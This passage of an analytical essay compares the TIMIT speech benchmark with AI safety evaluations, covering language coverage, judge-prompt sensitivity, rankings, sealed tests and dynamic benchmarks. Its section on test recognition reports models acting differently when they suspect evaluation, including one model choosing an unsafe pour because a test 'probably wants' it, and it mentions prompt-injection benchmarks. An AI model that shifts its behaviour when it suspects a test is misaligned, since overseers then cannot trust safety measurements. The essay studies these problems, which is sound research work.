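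Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic or take them from real conversations, but neither approach measures how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Until testers can measure this reliably, a low rate of bad behaviour is weaker evidence of safety in a model that often mentions being tested than in one too simple to notice.

### English prompts and single questions

Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 datasets (78%) were entirely in English. Yong and colleagues' 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications, cited in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found a "persistent and growing language gap" in safety research. Multilingual tests do exist, including *BabelSafe* (2026), which lists earlier collections that cover 10, 17 and 28 languages.

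Language affects some models' safety scores more than others'. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores for 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a larger set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other twelve scored an average of only 0.03 lower on the larger set, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Because a quarter of the larger set is in English, Gemini's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

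Models may be less safe in less common languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an openly available model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Tagalog. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from bad translations or from mistakes by the program that labelled the answers. No Yoruba speaker had checked the Yoruba results.

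A developer's claim to have tested a model in many languages can be hard to interpret. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) points out that readers will assume the tests in other languages were about as rigorous as the English ones, so its audit of 20 datasets judges each language separately, by how people wrote, translated and checked the material.

Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the 210 safety tests consist of one prompt and one answer. Such tests do not measure how a model responds when someone splits a request for dangerous instructions into innocent-looking steps, or when a distressed teenager reveals a problem only gradually. In a study that criticises benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn tests to save computing time, and tests in non-Latin scripts because not all of their models could handle them.

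### What private tests and newer tests add

Besides running published benchmarks, developers use private tests and hire experts to attack a model before release, which is known as red-teaming. An expert can follow up a suspicious answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of prompts. The EU's Code also calls for monitoring after release, which covers the languages and long conversations people actually use. These methods probably fill some of the gaps. But outsiders can rarely check a private test, the value of red-teaming depends on who does it and for how long, and monitoring detects a harm only once it has begun.

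Outside researchers also cover subjects that companies neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers averaged 0.77 and the outsiders 2.64. The comparison favours the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found their work by searching for studies of those subjects, but included developers' reports whether or not they discussed them. Outsiders also can't find out some things that the developer knows, such as how much it paid the people who labelled its data.

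New public tests also keep appearing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks for agents and finds that most categories of risk now have at least one devoted to them. Nine are mainly about groups of agents, a subject with no questions in the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied. Some specific dangers still have no test among the 40. For example, when an agent works for a long time, its software summarises the earlier part of the job to save space, and the summary may leave out a safety instruction.

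### Whether standardisation made the coverage uneven

These studies provide good evidence that coverage is uneven, but much less evidence about the cause. If standardisation had narrowed safety testing, the range of risks that researchers test for should have shrunk as certain tests became common. Röttger and colleagues' history shows that the subjects of safety datasets instead became more varied as their number grew. Researchers published nine up to the end of 2020, 33 in the next two years, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

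Safety testing also had little standardisation to cause the narrowing. Röttger and colleagues called companies' choice of tests "highly idiosyncratic" and argued for more standardisation, while Eriksson and colleagues described AI benchmarks in general as "far from standardised". Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks produced a monoculture in the methods AI researchers use, but this doesn't settle whether safety tests had a narrowing effect.

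Commercial motives help explain some of the gaps. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for AI developers. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business results or is required by regulation. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Ten people are a small sample, but the published reports fit this account. Developers gave much less detail on environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023, although they already knew how to measure it. Other subjects, such as privacy, may get little attention because good methods for evaluating them are lacking.

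Some evidence points towards standardisation. The share of new safety datasets that reused material from older ones rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2024. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it can also repeat the older datasets' omissions. For example, a dataset drawn from English prompts will leave out other languages unless somebody translates the prompts.

BBQ is the most plausible case of a common test displacing others. It supplies 96% of the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' collection, but that mostly reflects their decision to include only one bias benchmark. Desai and colleagues provide stronger evidence, finding that companies often report nothing else on bias. Showing displacement would require finding companies that used to publish results from several bias tests and dropped the others after adopting BBQ. The clearest decline that Reuel and colleagues describe does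 not follow that pattern. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, then mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. Meta would have found the subject harder to drop if it had been expected to publish results from the same bias test every time.

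## Where the comparison between TIMIT and AI safety tests holds and fails

As measurements, TIMIT and AI safety tests have many of the same weaknesses. Both leave out important cases, and small scoring choices can change the results of either. The comparison holds less well for how people use the results. Researchers used TIMIT to choose between methods, whereas a developer uses safety tests to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

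| Feature | TIMIT | AI safety tests | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leaves out conversation, noise and many accents | Often leave out long conversations, groups of agents and most languages | Yes |
| Scoring rules | Label folding changes the error rate | The wording of an AI judge's instructions changes the score | Yes |
| Test data | Same sentences since 1990 | Some fixed, many revised or replaced | Partly |
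| Answers | On the disc | Public for some tests, private for others | Partly |
| Cost of a replacement | Months of phoneticians' time | Experts' time, plus access to unreleased models | Partly |
| Main number | Phone error rate | None | No |
| Effect of a good score | A publication | Can affect training, safeguards and release | No |
| Recognition of the test | Does not arise | Can change how the model behaves | No |
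| What users need to know | Which method is better | How dangerous the model is | No |

### Data, answers and money

A safety test can change even when its questions stay the same, because an AI judge often scores the answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured this effect on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. Zhang collected answers from six models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade every answer under each of 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

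Label folding had a similar effect on TIMIT, removing up to a fifth of a recogniser's errors. But any laboratory could copy Lee and Hon's list of 39 classes. To repeat a safety result, another laboratory needs the same judge and the exact text of its instructions, and developers don't always publish these.

Publishing TIMIT's answers let researchers tune their systems to the test, but it also let anyone repeat an experiment. Outsiders may be unable to repeat in-house safety tests like Anthropic's because they have neither the questions nor the version of the model without safeguards. They then have to trust the company's results, although it has a commercial interest in the model.

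Cost is probably a weaker reason to keep using an old safety test than it was to keep using TIMIT. A leading AI developer can afford to replace a test whenever it likes, and the larger companies often do. An outside group may have more trouble because it needs experts to write the questions and a developer's permission to test a model before release.

Safety test scores also have much larger consequences. A good TIMIT result led to a paper and perhaps a grant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and partly because of a separate security incident. OpenAI also required closer monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. The company estimates that its monitoring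 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

Speech researchers competed to get the best TIMIT score, so a method's published results usually reflected a lot of effort. Developers have less incentive to try hard on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score can cost them money and delay a release. A company that made only a modest effort to bring out a model's abilities would get a more reassuring result, and readers might not notice.

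### Models that can recognise a test

A phone recogniser doesn't perform differently because it is being tested. If a customer sat in a soundproofed booth and read the sentence about greasy wash water, the program would do about as well as it did on TIMIT. It may do worse on telephone speech, but researchers can measure this by testing it on telephone speech, as Chigier did. A language model, by contrast, may act differently when its input looks like a test, and a more realistic test helps only if the model doesn't distinguish it from ordinary use.

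Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two models after an interaction whether it had been a test. The detection rate was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the newer model raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one. Someone who counted only those unprompted remarks would have thought that the newer model recognised tests less often.

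It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, and suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured unsafe rate would be 36%, compared with 39% without any suspicion. That error is small, and it could be smaller still, since suspicion may not explain the whole 15-point difference.

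Suspecting a test can also lead a model to take the unsafe action. In one *SayDo* episode, the model considered that it might be in a test where the right response was to refuse, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *SayDo* found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are better evidence than comparisons between episodes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, the size and direction of the effect varied between models, so no single correction would work for every model.

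Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. When the company examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during behaviour tests, it found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a reader needs to know both to adjust a safety score.

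### Rankings and danger levels

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are mainly good for ranking models. Models tend to keep the same order from one dataset to another, even when their scores change a lot.

The best-known evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set for ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which AlexNet won in 2012. They took 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave the labellers the original instructions. Then they tested dozens of existing models on the new pictures. These are five of them:

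| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse, usually by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

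new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model with 80% accuracy on the original pictures would therefore get about 68.6% of the new ones right.

Recht and colleagues think the models lost accuracy because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. Researchers had tuned their models to the original pictures for almost ten years, but this seems a less likely cause, because the newest models had benefited most from the tuning and generally lost less accuracy than older ones. Even a careful copy of a test can therefore be harder or easier than the original.

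Hardt's group built ImageNot, a picture collection designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet except in size and number of classes. Popular model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good for ranking methods but poor for predicting their error rates elsewhere.

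TIMIT partly fits this pattern, since its rankings were useful but not always right. Chigier's additions to a classifier helped about equally on clean and telephone speech, but extra training speech reversed the ranking of two of Loweimi and colleagues' methods.

A ranking is not enough for a safety decision. Suppose a developer requires strict safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities. These numbers are invented:

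| | Model A | Model B | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 38% | 44% | For neither |
| New tasks of the same kind | 53% | 59% | For both |

Model B is more capable on both tests, so the ranking holds. But the developer would release both models without strict safeguards after one test, and would release neither without them after the other.

Zhang's results show the same problem with real models. These are the shares of harmful answers under two of the 12 versions of the judge's instructions:

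| Model | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both versions rank the six models in the same order. But if a regulator set a limit of 20%, all six would pass under one version and three would fail under the other. Zhang had no human judgements to show which version was more accurate.

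The rankings from all 12 versions agreed well but not perfectly. Zhang measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so a typical change of wording reversed slightly less than one pair.

Rankings can still help with some safety decisions. If people have used a model for a year without serious harm, and a new one scores lower on every relevant test of dangerous abilities, the comparison is somewhat reassuring. But new models usually score higher. A developer can also rely less on exact thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company still has to judge whether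 the risk is acceptable, which it can't do from a ranking.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also require the rule for turning scores into decisions to reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful effects on the wider system. A TIMIT researcher who only wanted to know which recogniser was better could ignore these conditions.

Language models are also harder to rank than picture classifiers, because their developers train them on different data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same training for a task before testing it. TIMIT researchers did something similar for years by training on the same 3,696 sentences. Shared training is a sensible way to compare abilities, but it would not suit a test of behaviour, because the extra training could change the behaviour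 the test is meant to measure.

### Sealed and renewed tests

Keeping test data secret stops developers from training on it or tuning a model to it. NIST seems to have kept TIMIT's test data secret at first, before it published all the recordings in 1990.

Keeping tests secret may be less important for preventing tuning than one would expect. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems and found that even ten years of reusing popular test sets had caused little or no overfitting. Overfitting here means success on a test that doesn't carry over to similar data. Copies of test questions in the training data are a bigger concern. About 10% of the test pictures in CIFAR-100, a picture collection, have duplicates in its training set, and removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by as much as 14%. This risk is greater for language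 models because they train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where public tests appear.

A sealed test can keep scores comparable for years, but only for models that its owner agrees to test. Outsiders can't run older models on it or check its answers. Halberstadt was able to find doubtful labels in TIMIT because the labels were public. If a sealed virology test had a wrong answer, its owner might never find out.

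Regularly renewing a test also makes memorised answers less useful, and NIST did this in DARPA's speech contests. But scores on the old and new tests are not directly comparable. In the ImageNet replication, scores fell by more than ten points although the models had not changed. Running some old models on the new test solves this problem, and it allowed Recht and colleagues to fit a line connecting the two sets of scores. For safety tests, developers therefore have to keep old models available, including versions without safeguards.

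Renewing a test's questions can also show whether a ranking depended on the old ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares models' rankings on a fixed safety test with their rankings on newly generated questions. If the rankings disagree only in certain subjects, the paper suggests looking for faults in the test, such as questions that mix two skills. If they disagree evenly across subjects, the models themselves are the more likely cause. This is a reasonable starting point, though a model could also be weak in just one subject.

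### Tests made from hard cases

Some researchers have tried to make each new test harder than the last. People look for questions that the current model gets wrong, developers use those questions to train a better model, and the process repeats. *Dynabench* (2021), a platform for this kind of test, presented the method as a way to avoid saturation. Gray Swan's prompt injection competitions use a similar method.

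Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that the process can stop producing better models after three rounds. In their simplest version, the data for the next round are

Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, E₀, E₁, …, Eₜ),

where D₀ is the starting data and Eₜ contains the cases that the model in round t got wrong. If each model learned its data perfectly, no two models would make the same mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right. Real models are imperfect. If each gets a fraction ε of its data wrong, two of the three will sometimes share a mistake, and the vote will have an error rate on the order of ε². With ε at 5%, that is roughly 0.25%, ignoring constants.

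More rounds may not lower the error further. As hard cases accumulate, each earlier batch becomes a smaller part of the data, so a new model can get old cases wrong and still meet its overall target. Wrong labels make this worse, and they build up because a mislabelled question counts as a hard case when a model answers it correctly.

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a layered design, which runs several of these processes and combines their results. It can reduce the error to the order of ε³ but is much more complicated to organise.

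The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every such project will stall. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection. Workers read one of ten short passages and wrote statements that did or did not follow from it, with a bonus for fooling the current model. Other workers wrote ordinary statements, without a model to fool. On a separate test written mostly by experts, a model trained on the hard cases from the first group made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary statements. But after only four rounds the ordinary statements had given better results, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that collecting hard cases was a waste of effort.

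Both studies are about making better training data, so they apply only indirectly to safety tests. Still, they suggest that testers should keep some older attacks in each new test, in case models become vulnerable to them again. Testers should also be careful with subjects on which people disagree. In Zhang's experiment, the share of answers to copyright requests rated harmful changed by 39.6 points when the judge's instructions changed. A collection of hard copyright cases could therefore be full of disputed answers instead of dangerous ones.

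Scores are harder to compare between rounds when the organisers choose each round's questions because a particular model failed on them than when they replace questions in the ordinary way. The test becomes especially hard for that model, and perhaps for similar ones, so a change in the average score between rounds does not measure progress.

### Retirement, independent suites and audits

A planned retirement date, or a score at which a test stops counting, would keep developers from relying on a saturated test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a case where saturation misled people. Early comparisons suggested that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied to selected organisations was in fact much better at exploiting software flaws, but many of the tests were too close to their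 maximum scores to show it. (Some of the confusion came from results for an earlier version.)

A saturated test of dangerous abilities can still serve as a warning, since a model that passes everything clearly has the abilities tested, but the test can't show how much further those abilities go. Retiring a test breaks the series of scores, so testers should run both the old and new tests on several models before dropping the old one. They need to do this before the old test saturates, because two models that both score 100% on it can't be used to work out how its scale corresponds to the new one.

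Several independent test suites would make it harder for a model to look safe by doing well on just one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports scores for 12 models on four tests of AI agents. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest unsafe scores on AgentHarm (0.04) but the highest possible on AgentDojo (1.00), where hidden instructions succeeded every time. Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe score on AgentHarm (0.74) and the lowest on AgentDojo (0.40).

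The study measured overall agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S measures how far the models' total ranks are from the average total. W is 1 if all the tests rank the models identically. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average, and these four gave 0.10. So there was no sign of agreement, although InjecAgent contributed very little because 10 of the 11 models with complete results had an unsafe score of zero on it. The tests also cover different dangers, so their disagreement doesn't contradict Hardt's findings about picture datasets, which all tested much the same ability.

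Tests can also disagree because of how they treat unclear answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared small language models on several safety suites. On three suites, many answers were neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and the models' ranking depended on how the researchers counted them. The ranking was more stable on a simpler suite with fewer unclear answers.

When several suites are used, no single series of scores shows whether models are getting safer. Averaging models' ranks across tests can make the order of two models depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on one test and B beats A on another, so they tie. A weaker model, C, is then added, and it places between them on the first test and last on the second. A now ranks first and second, while B ranks third and first, so A leads although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt warns that adding weak models to popular collections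 of tests can reorder the leaders in this way. Publishing each result separately avoids this problem but lets a developer draw attention to its best one.

Coverage audits, which compare what tests measure with a list of known dangers, don't affect comparability until somebody acts on them. An audit that only counts tests can still give false comfort. The study of agent benchmarks found that all nine benchmarks devoted mainly to groups of agents run in simulated settings with a limited set of tools. It found none devoted mainly to robustness, such as whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a task.

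Test makers can act on an audit and still keep new scores comparable with old ones. NIST, for example, could have left TIMIT's 192 core sentences unchanged, recorded an extra test set of Black speakers, and asked laboratories to report the error rate on that set separately. An overall average that included the new speakers would not have been comparable with earlier results.
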